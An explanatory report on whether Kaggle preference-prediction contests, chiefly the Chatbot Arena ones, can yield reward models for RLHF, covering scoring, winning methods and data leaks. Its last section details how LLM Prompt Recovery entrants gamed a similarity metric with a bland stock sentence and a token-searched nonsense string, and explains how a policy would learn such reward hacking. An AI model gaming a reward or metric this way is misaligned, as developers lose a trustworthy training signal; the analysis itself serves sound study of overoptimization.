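# Can crowdsourced prediction contests produce reward models fit for alignment training?

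## What a reward model does and how prediction contests are scored

A reward model is a program, usually an adapted language model, that reads a prompt and an AI system's answer and scores how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to train a chatbot to give higher-scoring answers. In a prediction contest, teams compete to forecast outcomes that the organizers keep hidden, and the best forecasts win prizes. In some contests held since 2024, teams have predicted which of two chatbot answers a person will prefer, which a reward model also has to predict.

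Alignment training, the stage of development that should make a system behave as people want, often needs a good reward model, and a contest is a cheap way to get many independent attempts at one. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena, offered $100,000 in prizes for predicting its users' votes and suggested that the contest could be a testbed for reward modeling. For comparison, Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mentions data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million that open research groups could not afford. The prizes pay for modeling work, but the organizer still has to supply the votes, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes data collection as a critical bottleneck of the whole method.

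It is not yet known whether a winning entry would remain reliable as a training signal. No published study appears to have trained a language model against a contest winner, so the evidence is indirect.

### From human choices to a trained model

The main use of reward models is in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The method starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Researchers call the model in this role the policy. The summarization experiment in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) shows the steps that follow:

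1. **Collect choices.** The researchers took Reddit posts, gathered summaries of each from several sources, including the current policy, and asked people to pick the better summary in each pair.
2. **Fit a reward model.** They trained another model to predict, from a post and one summary, the log odds that people would judge that summary the better one.
3. **Train the policy against it.** The policy wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring summaries more likely.

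The cycle can repeat, with people comparing answers from the updated policy to give the reward model new examples. A contest entry normally has no second round because the organizers fix the training data at the start.

Most reward models rest on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength p, and that answer A beats answer B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). If we write each strength as e^r, where the score r can be any number, the formula becomes

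P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 people in 100 would choose A. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. Lambert points out that only the difference matters, so a score by itself has no fixed meaning.

Developers attach a small output layer to a language model so that it produces one score per answer. They then adjust the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −ln P(chosen answer beats rejected answer). In the example above, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B.

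For the reinforcement learning itself, a common algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes it, maximizes the expected reward while keeping the policy close to where it started. The version in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) makes the trade-off explicit. There the policy has to maximize

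r_total = r_PM − λ · D_KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

Here r_PM is the reward model's score, D_KL measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy, and λ sets the size of the penalty for that movement. When λ is small, training can move the policy far from its starting point to raise the score.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the recorded pairs, without a separate reward model. A model that won a contest would have no obvious use in DPO, except perhaps to label new pairs.

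A reward model can also improve answers without any change to the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to the same prompt and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models this way. A policy generated 16 answers to each test question, each reward model ranked them, and the researchers graded only the top-ranked answer.

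RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a language model's pretraining. In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert places it beside instruction tuning and a newer form of reinforcement learning for tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics. Preference training deals largely with style and tastes that are hard to quantify, so its reward is at best a proxy for quality. A policy trained too hard against that proxy can score higher even as its outputs get worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

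### How a contest works

Jeff Howe coined the term "crowdsourcing" in *Wired* magazine. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2023) applies it to computational contests, where an organization poses the problem and a community volunteers solutions. The best-known host of these contests is Kaggle, which started in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2017.

The organizer chooses a single metric, publishes a training set of examples with their outcomes, and prepares a test set whose outcomes it keeps secret. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) describes how Kaggle divides the test examples into a public and a private part and shuffles them together, so that teams should not know which example belongs where. Kaggle's server scores every submission on both parts but shows only the public score, which appears on the public leaderboard.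 After the deadline Kaggle reveals the private leaderboard, which alone decides the winners. In some contests teams submit code that runs on Kaggle's machines, and they never see the test examples.

Two leaderboards are necessary because teams learn from the one they can see. A team that submits a hundred variants and keeps the one with the best public score has partly fitted its choice to the public examples. That score is no longer an unbiased estimate of how well the model does on new examples. *The Ladder* (2015) describes this problem.

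The M5 Forecasting contest, on Walmart sales, is a severe example of this. According to *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025), many top teams multiplied their forecasts by factors such as 1.02 or 1.05 because sales were rising in the public period and had risen every previous June. Sales did not rise in June 2016, and some teams from the public top 100 fell sharply in the final ranking, while some that had not scaled their forecasts climbed 1,000 to 5,000 places.

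M5 was an extreme case. Across Kaggle contests, Bönisch and Losaria put the average gap between a submission's public and private scores at 5–10% of the range of public scores. But a few very bad submissions widen that range, so a gap that is small relative to it can still change the order of the top entries.

### Log loss

Entrants in a contest on chatbot preferences usually submit probabilities. If ties are allowed, they submit the probabilities of three outcomes for each pair of answers: the voter chose A, chose B or called a tie. The contest tracker clist.by lists log loss, where lower is better, as the metric of the 2024 Chatbot Arena contest. Log loss is the average of −ln p over all test examples, where p is the probability the entry gave to the outcome that occurred.

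| Probability given to the outcome that occurred | Penalty (−ln p) |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 1/3 | 1.099 |
| 0.10 | 2.303 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 |

An entry can assign a probability of one third each to A, B and tie without using the answers. It then scores −ln(1/3) = ln 3, about 1.099, on every example regardless of how people voted, so its final score is also 1.099. If voters choose A 40% of the time, B 40% and a tie 20%, an entry that predicts those frequencies every time gets a better score, about 1.055, also without using the answers.

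One confident mistake at p = 0.01 adds as much loss as about 44 good predictions at p = 0.90, so teams have a strong reason to get their confidence right as well as their ranking.

Log loss has the same form as the penalty that developers minimize when they fit a Bradley–Terry reward model, which is largely why the contests look relevant to RLHF. But a contest entry may read both answers together and return three probabilities, one of them for a tie, while PPO needs one score for one answer, and the basic Bradley–Terry formula doesn't allow for ties. Developers would have to convert such an entry before using it with PPO.

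The two uses also treat confidence differently. Doubling all of a reward model's scores can change its log loss a great deal, but best-of-n still picks the same answers. In PPO with the penalty given earlier, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving λ, which developers can set as they like. So a team can rise in a contest by better adjusting its model's confidence, even though that change would make little difference in training.

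### What the private leaderboard leaves untested

For someone who wants to use a contest winner in training, there are three separate things to find out:

- Does the predictor work on new votes from the same source?
- Does it work on prompts, voters and answering models from elsewhere?
- Does it work on answers from a policy that has trained to please it?

An ordinary contest measures only how well a model predicts new votes from the same source, because the data is split at random. Roelofs and colleagues describe the private score as an approximation of a model's expected loss over the distribution from which the test examples came. The score doesn't estimate performance on a different distribution, and they explicitly exclude performance drops from such shifts from their study, since measuring them takes another kind of experiment.

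Even the result on same-source votes can mislead if the contest data has leakage, meaning information that reveals the answer but would be absent in real use. For example, if the organizer's file listed the preferred answer first more often than chance, an entry could exploit the order and learn nothing about quality. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls leakage the most important pitfall in evaluation and counts test data as leaked as soon as anyone has shared it online or sent it to a model. One good defense is to score entries on data created after they were submitted. A Kaggle contest run by the trading firm Optiver did this with stock prices, as Bönisch and Losaria describe, and the private scores improved far less than the public ones.

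Fresh data from the same source does not help against a spurious feature, which is a property that predicts the label in the data at hand without being what the label should measure. Answer length is a likely example. If voters on one website tend to pick longer answers, length predicts votes in the training set, the public test set and the private test set. It will also predict votes cast on the same site next month. An entry that relies on length can rank well without breaking any rules, but it will misjudge answers for people who want a short reply. WSDM, the conference behind a later Chatbot Arena contest, lists similar faults in language models that are simply prompted to act as judges. These models may favor the answer shown first, the wordier answer, or their own.

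Malik and colleagues found some direct evidence that a change of setting hurts. They trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. Results dropped significantly when the reward model was trained from a different base model than the policy, or when its training prompts came from a different collection than the PPO prompts. They conclude that accuracy on a benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF.

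A policy in training poses a harder problem than a new website, because it moves toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers scored highly by mistake. The answers in a contest's test set come from chatbots that never trained against the entry. If a predictor wildly overrates one answer in a hundred, only about 2% of random test pairs contain such an answer, so the flaw barely affects the predictor's contest score. Best-of-16 sampling picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers, so it has about a 15% chance of picking an overrated one. With 100 samples, the chance is 63%. PPO can make the problem worse by training the policy to produce overrated answers more often.

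*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests that this drift hurts the policy's performance. It corrects the reward model for the difference between the answers the reward model was trained on and those the policy now writes. The corrected version had a higher win rate than plain PPO on chatbot and summarization tasks, with two families of base models.

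## How the winning entries in the Chatbot Arena contests worked

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people compare chatbots. A visitor types a prompt and reads answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can then pick either answer, declare a tie or judge both bad, and learns the models' names only after voting (*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, 2026). In two Kaggle contests, teams competed to predict these votes.

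### The two contests

LMSYS opened its contest on May 2, 2024, and planned to close it on August 5. The training file held 57,477 conversations, according to *LoRA-LiteE* (Yang, Tao and Fan, 2024), and LMSYS announced a hidden test set of 25,000 more. The answers came from over 70 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2, Gemini and Mistral. Voters could declare a tie, so entries gave three probabilities for each pair of answers, and Kaggle scored them by log loss. The 1,849 teams competed for $100,000 in prizes: $25,000 for first place, $20,000 each for second through fourth, and $15,000 for fifth.

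Most of the announcement is about finding out what users like. Near the end of the background section, LMSYS writes that the contest "could also be one of the best testbeds for reward modeling".

The follow-up, the 2025 WSDM Cup, ran from November 18, 2024, to February 3, 2025, with $50,000 from Kaggle. It used votes in many languages and allowed only two outcomes, A or B. The organizers asked for "auto-raters", models that evaluate chatbots in place of human judges. They wrote that building these models "also aligns with the concept of reward models or preference models" in RLHF. Neither announcement mentions a plan to train a policy against the entries.

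### How much better than guessing

clist.by has the 119th-placed entry of the 2024 contest at a log loss of 1.00, in standings dated August 13. Every team above it, including the prizewinners, therefore scored 1.00 or lower after rounding. An entry that gave each outcome one third would have scored ln 3, or 1.099. (Another CLIST page has the 101st place at 1.02 on August 6, but the final ranking rests on test data that LMSYS collected after the deadline, so the two figures may not come from the same test.)

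The gap looks small. In terms of probability, the 119th entry gave the actual outcome about 37% on average (the geometric mean, e^(−1.00)), compared with 33% for guessing. Knowing how often people call a tie would hardly have helped. In an earlier public release of Arena votes, 29.4% were ties, according to *TODO* (2024), a paper on training with ties. If the wins split evenly between A and B, an entry that always predicted those frequencies would score about 1.095.

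Votes are also noisy, so even a perfect predictor would have a high log loss. Suppose that for every pair of answers, 60% of voters would choose one, 20% the other, and 20% a tie. A predictor that output exactly these probabilities would still have a log loss of 0.95. Nobody knows the lowest achievable log loss for Arena votes, so it is hard to say how much the winning entries could be improved.

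Much of the improvement over guessing takes only modest effort. Daoyuan Li, whose team finished fourth, later released *pairjudge*, a software library for training such models (Li, 2024). As a demonstration, Li trained a model with half a billion parameters for about 25 minutes on one consumer graphics card. It scored 1.050 on 2,000 held-out pairs from the contest's public data, about halfway between the score for guessing and 1.00. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ.

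A model can also predict votes without reading the answers. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) predicts the winner from the prompt and the names of the two chatbots. On 41,507 held-out comparisons among 34 models, it beat both an equal-probability guess, which the paper calls "extremely weak", and a predictor that used only each chatbot's overall standing. A predictor that doesn't read the answers has no value as a reward model, because every answer during RLHF comes from the same policy and the model's name can't distinguish between them. Contest entries did read the answers, but an entry could have gained points in a similar way by recognizing the typical style of a strong chatbot.

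### First place: large models distilled into a small one

Golubev, an engineer at the cloud company Nebius who finished 33rd, briefly describes the winning method in *Chatbot Arena Human Preference Predictions*. The winner, Yang Zhou, started with a model of about 70 billion parameters, such as Llama-3-70B or Qwen2-72B, and trained it in five folds, which means splitting the data into five parts and leaving out a different part in each of five training runs.

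Zhou could not submit models this large because entries had to run on Kaggle's hardware. Golubev treats it as a feat that another entrant, Chris Deotte, ran a 33-billion-parameter model on two of Kaggle's T4 graphics cards. Zhou therefore used the large models to train a smaller one, Gemma-2-9B, a method known as distillation.

In distillation the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

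KL(t ‖ s) = Σ t_j · ln(t_j / s_j),

where t_j and s_j are the probabilities that teacher and student give to outcome j. Suppose the teacher gives A 0.50, B 0.30 and a tie 0.20, and the student gives 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. The penalty is about 0.025, and it falls to zero when the student's numbers match the teacher's. Had the student trained on the single human vote instead, say a vote for A, the ordinary log loss would have kept pushing its probability for A toward 1. The teacher's numbers carry the extra information that this pair was a close call. That matters a great deal when the votes are as noisy as Arena's.

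Zhou did this once per fold, producing five versions of Gemma. All five were fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which, as Yang and colleagues explain, freezes the original weight matrices and learns a small addition to each. The addition is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix with 16 million entries, a rank-64 addition has only 512,000 numbers to learn. Zhou averaged the five sets of LoRA layers into one, so each test pair needed one model run instead of the five an ordinary ensemble would need. Golubev gives no score for the averaged model against the five separate ones, so it is unclear whether averaging reduced accuracy, or by how much. The whole procedure used a cluster of eight A100 cards.

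According to its model card, Zhou's released model reads the question, answer A and answer B as one text. A final layer turns the network's state at the last token into three numbers, and a softmax converts them into probabilities that A wins, B wins or the two tie. The model has no output for a single answer. The card lists the model as English only and says its purpose is to mimic human preference between two answers.

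### Fourth place: more data and careful packing

Li's team published its method in more detail. Li reports in *LMSYS – Chatbot Arena Human Preference Prediction Solution*, on GitHub, that the team also used Gemma-2-9B, which did much better in its trials than Llama 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B. After removing duplicates, the team added 33,000 conversations to the official 55,000. These probably came from a set of 33,000 votes that Arena had released earlier. In that release, Arena cited an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2, which gives some idea of what free votes are worth to an outside team.

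The team divided the pairs into 20 folds but ran only one split, training on 95% of the pairs and holding out 5% for validation. This first model took about ten hours to train on four A100 GPUs.

Li's team next created pseudo-labels using UltraFeedback, a large collection of chatbot answers scored by GPT-4. They took 30,000 items from it and had the first model predict how Arena voters would have voted on them. They then trained a new model from scratch on the human and machine labels together, over 100,000 examples, in about 15 hours. According to *pairjudge*, the machine labels were full probability distributions, and the new model learned from them with a KL loss, much as Zhou's student did. Li describes the pseudo-labeling step as decisive for reaching gold-medal level but gives no figure. *This Repo is for Kaggle*, which describes another entry, reports reducing each pseudo-label to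 a single winning outcome and suggests in hindsight that a KL loss might have been better.

Long conversations can exceed the model's maximum input length. If a program simply cuts the text at that point, it can lose all of answer B, and the model then learns to compare two answers after seeing only one. Li's code adds rounds of conversation from the start until one no longer fits. It then shortens that round, giving up to 20% of the remaining tokens to the prompt and up to 40% to each answer, and marks every cut with dots. If fewer than 80 tokens remain, it drops that round and everything after it. One drawback is that the model may miss the end of a long conversation, which the voter could have had most in mind.

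At prediction time, the team ran each pair twice, the second time with the answers swapped, and averaged the results. If the model gave an answer a 0.55 chance of winning when it came first and 0.41 when it came second, the team submitted 0.48.

Other entries look broadly similar. In *lmsys-arena*, part of the third-place solution, rbiswasfc fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at lower precision. The Llama runs took about 12 hours and the Gemma runs about 20. *This Repo is for Kaggle* combined Gemma-2-9B with Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller Gemma. A contest can attract well over a thousand teams, but the best-documented entries use the same family of base models and largely the same votes, so they may well make the same errors. Given the drop that *RewardBench 2* found when base models differ, a Gemma classifier would also be a doubtful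 choice for training a Llama policy, for example.

### What changed in the WSDM Cup

Without ties, the WSDM task was closer to ordinary reward modeling, because a Bradley–Terry model also has only two outcomes. A team could have entered a scalar reward model almost unchanged, by scoring each answer separately and predicting that the one with the higher score would win. The contest also switched to many languages, which made an English-only model like Zhou's a poor starting point.

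One entry with public code, *kaggle_wsdmcup_multilingual_chatbot_arena* (ohmatheus, 2024), combined Gemma-2-9B with hand-made features of the text. Gemma-2-9B had also been the favorite base model the summer before. The project page records no final rank, and the last change to the code came three weeks before the deadline, so we can use the entry as an example of what entrants tried but can't infer from it what won.

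### Rules outside the model: empty and identical answers

Some of the fourth-place team's predictions did not come from its model. A few answers in the Arena data are empty, and in some pairs the two answers are identical. For these Li's code overwrites the model's output with fixed numbers:

| Case | A wins | B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A is empty | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Answer B is empty | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
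| The answers are identical | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.88 |

The code applies the rule for identical answers last, so two matching empty answers count as a likely tie.

Li chose the numbers after looking at the training set. They are cautious because voters sometimes pick an empty answer, perhaps by mistake. If the row for an empty answer A matches the true frequencies, submitting it gives an average log loss of 0.44 per pair. A bolder prediction of 0.98 for B and 0.01 for each of the other outcomes would average 0.57, because log loss heavily penalizes assigning such a low probability to an outcome that then occurs.

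Handling empty answers with rules was sensible in the contest, but those rules are a few lines in the prediction script and are not part of the trained weights. If a developer uses the weights in RLHF and the policy produces an empty answer, the reward is whatever the network computes for it. The contest score does not reflect that value, because the script replaced the network's output for every test pair that contained an empty answer. If the network rates an empty answer above a clumsy one, training could teach the policy to give empty answers.

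The developer can add a rule that gives empty answers a very low reward. But Li's script checks for only a few exact strings, such as a pair of brackets with nothing or a space between them, so it would miss an answer that consists of a single period. This gap was harmless with a fixed test set, where such answers were presumably rare. A policy under training can produce thousands of them if they score well, and the developer then needs another rule.

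The rule for identical answers is unnecessary in RLHF because a scalar reward model already gives both answers the same score.

### Which ingredients would carry over

| Ingredient | Entry | Value for a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Distilling 70B-class teachers | First place | General: softer targets for noisy votes, and a model cheap enough to score many answers |
| Averaging five adapters | First place | General: one model to run instead of five |
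| 33,000 extra Arena votes | Fourth place | General, but most useful for Arena-like prompts |
| 30,000 pseudo-labels | Fourth place | Partial: new prompts and answers, no new human judgments |
| Proportional truncation | Fourth place | General for long conversations, though a scalar model needs room for only one answer |
| Averaging both answer orders | Fourth place | Only for models that read two answers at once |
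| Softening all probabilities slightly | *This Repo is for Kaggle* | Contest score only |
| Fixed numbers for empty and identical answers | Fourth place | Contest score only |

This sorting is a judgment based on how the methods work. The teams did not publish tests that remove one ingredient at a time, and the only ingredient with a reported number is the averaging of answer orders.

The value of pseudo-labels is the hardest to judge. They expose the model to prompts that Arena visitors never typed, which should help it outside the contest distribution. But the labels come from a model trained on Arena preferences, so if that model overrates some kind of answer, the second model will learn the same mistake from 30,000 more examples.

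The softening step is the clearest case of work that only a contest rewards. *This Repo is for Kaggle* used a temperature of 1.03, meaning that the team divided the model's raw outputs by 1.03 before turning them into probabilities. A prediction of 0.90, with 0.05 for each of the other outcomes, becomes 0.89. The order of the three outcomes never changes. Miscalibrated confidence can cost a lot of log loss all the same. On a test set of their own, Yang and colleagues had a Gemma-2-9B model that picked the right outcome 72.3% of the time and still scored 1.27, worse than guessing one third each. (Their accuracies, which run up to 86.9%, are not comparable with contest results.)

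### Turning a pairwise classifier into a reward

Zhou's and Li's models both read two answers and return three numbers, so they need converting before PPO can use them. Each of the few ways to do this has a drawback.

The simplest is to compare every new answer with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt. The classifier's probabilities then give a score directly, with a tie counted as half a win:

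reward = P(answer beats reference) + ½ · P(tie).

This reward can increase less and less as the policy improves. Once the policy's answers score 0.97 against the reference, even a much better answer can gain only 0.03. The developer would then need stronger references or would have to switch to log odds, which have no upper limit but magnify small errors in probabilities near 0 and 1.

Alternatively, the policy can write several answers to each prompt, and the classifier can compare every pair. An answer's reward is then its average result against the others. For 16 answers, comparing each pair in both orders takes 16 × 15 = 240 runs of the classifier, each over a text that contains two answers. Comparing each answer only with a reference answer, in both orders, takes 32 runs. A scalar reward model needs 16 runs over shorter texts.

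Running both answer orders doubles the computation, but Li's measurements suggest that running only one is risky. The small model from the *pairjudge* demonstration changed its verdict on 29.2% of the 2,000 held-out pairs when the two answers were swapped. Averaging the two orders removes this dependence by construction, but it improved log loss only from 1.0496 to 1.0462, and accuracy fell from 45.6% to 45.1%, which Li attributes to noise. Most of the flips probably happened on pairs where the model was close to undecided. Li warns that this model was trained quickly. The 9-billion-parameter contest entry may be much more consistent, but Li gives no flip rate for it.

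In a contest, 0.003 of log loss is a minor gain. In RLHF, the same bias could do more harm if the answer order varied at random, since the policy would get different rewards for the same text. Always putting the reference first would make the reward consistent but not necessarily accurate.

Averaging does not remove cycles. A pairwise classifier can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.6. No set of scores can reproduce that, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Whether A or B gets the higher reward then depends on the reference. With C as the reference, A gets a reward of 0.4 and B gets 0.6, so training favors B even though the classifier prefers A when it compares the two directly.

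Even without a cycle, pairwise probabilities may not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. If A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.6, the formula multiplies the odds, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so A must beat C with probability 0.69. A pairwise classifier can output 0.55 instead. Some evidence suggests that real votes break the rule as well. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) is about failures in Chatbot Arena of Luce's axiom, a general choice rule that reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are two options. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that Arena votes between chatbots violate the stronger forms of transitivity, yet GPT-4 beat every other model in the sample more than half the time. That is mildly encouraging for best-of-n, which needs only a best answer and not consistent scores for the rest. But these results concern whole chatbots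 over many prompts, and preferences between answers to a single prompt could be more or less consistent.

Ties cause a different problem. A developer can add a threshold to a scalar model so that it predicts a tie whenever two scores are close, but it is harder to settle what a tie means. *DIAL* (2026), a study of position bias in language models that act as judges, uses 7,738 Arena records with 814 ordinary ties and 1,494 votes of "both bad". The contest had a single label for ties, so the "both bad" votes count as ties there unless LMSYS discarded them. Two excellent answers and two useless ones then get the same label, and a model trained on the contest labels can't recover the distinction. Under the reference method, a useless answer matched with a useless reference would get half credit. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* avoids this in its own analysis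 by counting a tie as half a win for each answer and keeping "both bad" as a separate outcome.

But a contest entry has at least learned how common ties are. In *DIAL*, the judges called a tie on 0.2% to 17.5% of the Arena pairs, while people chose one of the two tie options on about 30%.

The most practical way to convert a winning entry into an ordinary scalar reward model is probably to distill it once more. A developer could have the contest model label many pairs of answers, each in both orders, and then fit the scalar model to those labels. The compute-heavy comparisons would be needed only once. Because the scalar model gives each answer a single score on its own, it can't be biased by answer order or produce cyclic preferences, but it would inherit the contest model's other errors. Nobody seems to have published such a conversion.

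Li's advice is mixed. The *pairjudge* page lists reward signals for RLHF among the library's uses, but further down it reads: "If you need a scalar reward for PPO-style RLHF, use TRL." TRL is a Hugging Face library with a standard trainer for Bradley–Terry reward models. Li recommends the contest recipe for evaluation, reranking answers and labeling data.

### Later use of the winning models

Zhou's model is available for download, and Li's code is still available as *pairjudge*. Some lower-profile entries are also public, such as RoschildRui's *LMSYS_Gemma2_QLoRA_ft*, a Gemma-2-9B model whose Hugging Face page shows no download count and offers no hosted version. Nobody appears to have trained a policy against a winning entry or published an independent evaluation of one as a reward model.

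*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which appeared two months after the LMSYS contest ended, scored reward models on human preference votes from Arena and could have included the winning entries. It instead compared purpose-built reward models, such as Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and the Skywork and InternLM2 series, and language models prompted to act as judges. On mathematics prompts, Nemotron matched the voters' choices 62.65% of the time and InternLM2-7B-Reward only 45.77%. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of Arena votes might have beaten both on that measure, since its training data would have come from the same source as the test votes.

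## Data leaks and scoring exploits found in contests

Anyone who picks a reward model by its contest rank assumes that the rank reflects skill at predicting preferences. In several contests, high ranks came partly from something else, such as a clue left in the files or a metric that overrated certain strings. None of the well-documented cases comes from a preference contest, but the same faults could occur in one, and some would do far more damage in RLHF than others.

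### Clues left in the data

Kaggle staff, looking back over their own contests in 2025, described four leaks of this kind.

In the 2021 SETI contest, entrants searched telescope recordings for signals from alien technology. Nobody has a confirmed example of such a signal, so the organizers inserted simulated ones into real recordings. File timestamps and the precision of the stored numbers revealed which recordings they had altered, so a program could sort the files without looking for a signal. The organizers relaunched the contest with new data.

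In TalkingData's 2018 contest, entrants predicted which clicks on mobile ads would lead to an app download, and the order of the rows gave information about the answer. In Google's Predict AI Model Runtime (2023), where entrants estimated how fast AI programs would run under different settings, the leak came from a shared random seed. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. For example, if an organizer shuffles two files with the same seed, an entrant who works out the shuffle in the file with known answers can undo it in the other.

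In the LANL Earthquake contest (2019), entrants predicted the time left before a laboratory earthquake from a recording of the sounds that preceded it. The leak was outside the contest's files, in a published paper that described the data the organizers used as the test set.

An entry that relied entirely on timestamps or row order would be useless as a reward model. An answer that the policy has just written has no row number, so the entry would have nothing to go on. A partial leak is more dangerous because the entry still looks sensible. Suppose row order gave away the outcome of one Arena pair in ten, and an entry put a probability of 0.99 on the right outcome for those pairs. Suppose it scored only 1.05 on the rest, about the level of Li's 25-minute demonstration model. Its log loss would be

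0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 1.05 ≈ 0.95,

comfortably better than the 0.99 that CLIST lists for 79th place in the 2024 Chatbot Arena contest. As a reward model it would be no better than the demonstration model. It might be worse, since a network that can read the answer from the row order has less reason to learn anything from the text of those pairs.

The LANL type of leak would do less harm in RLHF. If test votes appeared in a public file and a team trained on them, the model would still have learned from real human choices and could apply what it learned to new answers. But its score would be too high, and a developer comparing it with an entry that didn't use the leaked votes could easily pick the worse model.

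### A metric that rewarded vague and meaningless text

In Kaggle's LLM Prompt Recovery contest, which ended in April 2024, entrants saw a text and a version of it that Google's Gemma model had rewritten, and had to guess the instruction Gemma had followed. The hidden test set had about 1,300 examples, according to one entrant's notes, *Business Understanding*. The organizers gave teams only one sample to train on (payanotty, 2024, *LLM_Prompt_Recovery*).

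Many different instructions can produce the same rewrite, so the organizers could not ask for an exact match. They used a small language model called sentence-t5-base to turn the guess and the true instruction into vectors, u and v, and scored the guess by the cube of the cosine of the angle between them:

score = (u · v / (|u| |v|))³.

Identical instructions score 1. Cubing lowers the scores of poor matches, so a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.73 and 0.8 becomes 0.51.

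Closeness between vectors only roughly follows closeness in meaning. Yüksel's *Adversarial inputs in embedding spaces* gives an example where the true instruction was to turn a text into a sea shanty. A guess that asked for a song scored 0.64, "Make this text better" scored 0.62, and a guess that asked for rap scored 0.59. An entrant who noticed that the rewrite was a song therefore scored only 0.02 higher than one who guessed nothing specific, and an entrant who guessed the wrong type of song scored lower than both.

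Entrants soon looked for the sentence that scored best on average, which they called a mean prompt. One widely shared example asked for an improved text, "maintaining the original meaning but altering the tone". *Solution Summary*, by the same entrant as *Business Understanding*, reports that submitting that sentence for every example scored 0.63 on the public leaderboard. In clist.by's *Standings LLM Prompt Recovery*, 468th place has a final score of 0.63 and 1,332nd has 0.61. Although this compares a public score with final ones, a fixed sentence submitted regardless of either text seems to have scored higher than most entrants did.

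Teams that did use a language model often attached such a sentence to its guess. In *Iteration 07 pause and analysis*, the same entrant reports that this raised the score of predictions by Mixtral, a much larger model, from 0.61 to 0.63. The gain equals the entrant's estimate of the uncertainty in a leaderboard score, so the result is weak evidence alone, but other teams found the same thing. payanotty suggests that this happens because Sentence-t5 averages the vectors of all the tokens (words and word pieces) in a text, so joining two guesses works roughly like averaging two predictions. In *Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition*, one silver medalist writes that the team appended generic prompts "to game the metric".

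The best-scoring text did not have to be English. Yüksel describes a simple search for it:

1. Take a pool of plausible instructions.
2. For the first position in a new string, try every token in the model's vocabulary and keep the one with the highest average score against the pool.
3. Do the same for each later position, then go through the whole string again.

With ten positions and two passes, this produced "Text this PieceICWLISHTION aslucrarea", which scored higher on average than any of Yüksel's natural sentences. "Lucrarea" is Romanian for "the work". *LLM Prompt Recoveryコンペの振り返り* (ktm, 2024), a set of Japanese slides reviewing the contest, reports that the teams in first to fifth place and in tenth all added it to their guesses. The winner called the method an adversarial attack and said the appended string could raise a score by up to 0.05.

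The cause was a software fault. Sentence-t5 normally adds a special marker to the end of every text and treats it as one token. The contest's scoring program used a different version of the software, which by default split that marker into four ordinary characters. ktm explains that "lucrarea" lies close to those characters in the model's vector space, for reasons nobody seems to know. Presumably every true instruction ended with the split marker, so adding "lucrarea" to any guess moved it closer to all of them.

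A meaningless string raised the score more than either of two legitimate methods. ktm's team gained 0.01 to 0.02 by training a model to predict which words in the rewritten text had come from the instruction. Predicting the tone that the instruction asked for added 0.01.

The exploit became widely known only when the winner explained it. During the contest, other entrants saw some teams climb slowly to 0.70 but didn't know how, and *Solution Summary* later called the method "black magic". The organizers appear to have let the ranking stand, since ktm still presented those teams as the top finishers in July. *StyleRec* (2025), which introduces a data set for the same kind of task, also reports flaws in sentence-similarity metrics.

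About 2,000 people, each with up to five submissions a day, searched for answers that scored highly on the similarity metric. They found a vague answer that was never very wrong and a nonsense string that scored higher than it should have. In RLHF, the metric would be the reward model and the entrants would be the policy, so training would push the policy toward the same exploits.

The KL penalty in PPO would discourage a nonsense string more than a bland stock sentence. Suppose the starting policy gives each token of a ten-token nonsense string a probability of 1 in 100,000. A policy that learns to add the string every time increases D_KL by about 10 × ln(100,000), or 115. If λ is 0.01, the penalty subtracts 1.15 points of reward, which may be more than the string adds. But a bland stock sentence is already fairly likely under the starting policy, so the penalty barely discourages it. Best-of-n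 also guards better against the nonsense string, because a handful of samples will almost never include it but may well include the bland sentence.

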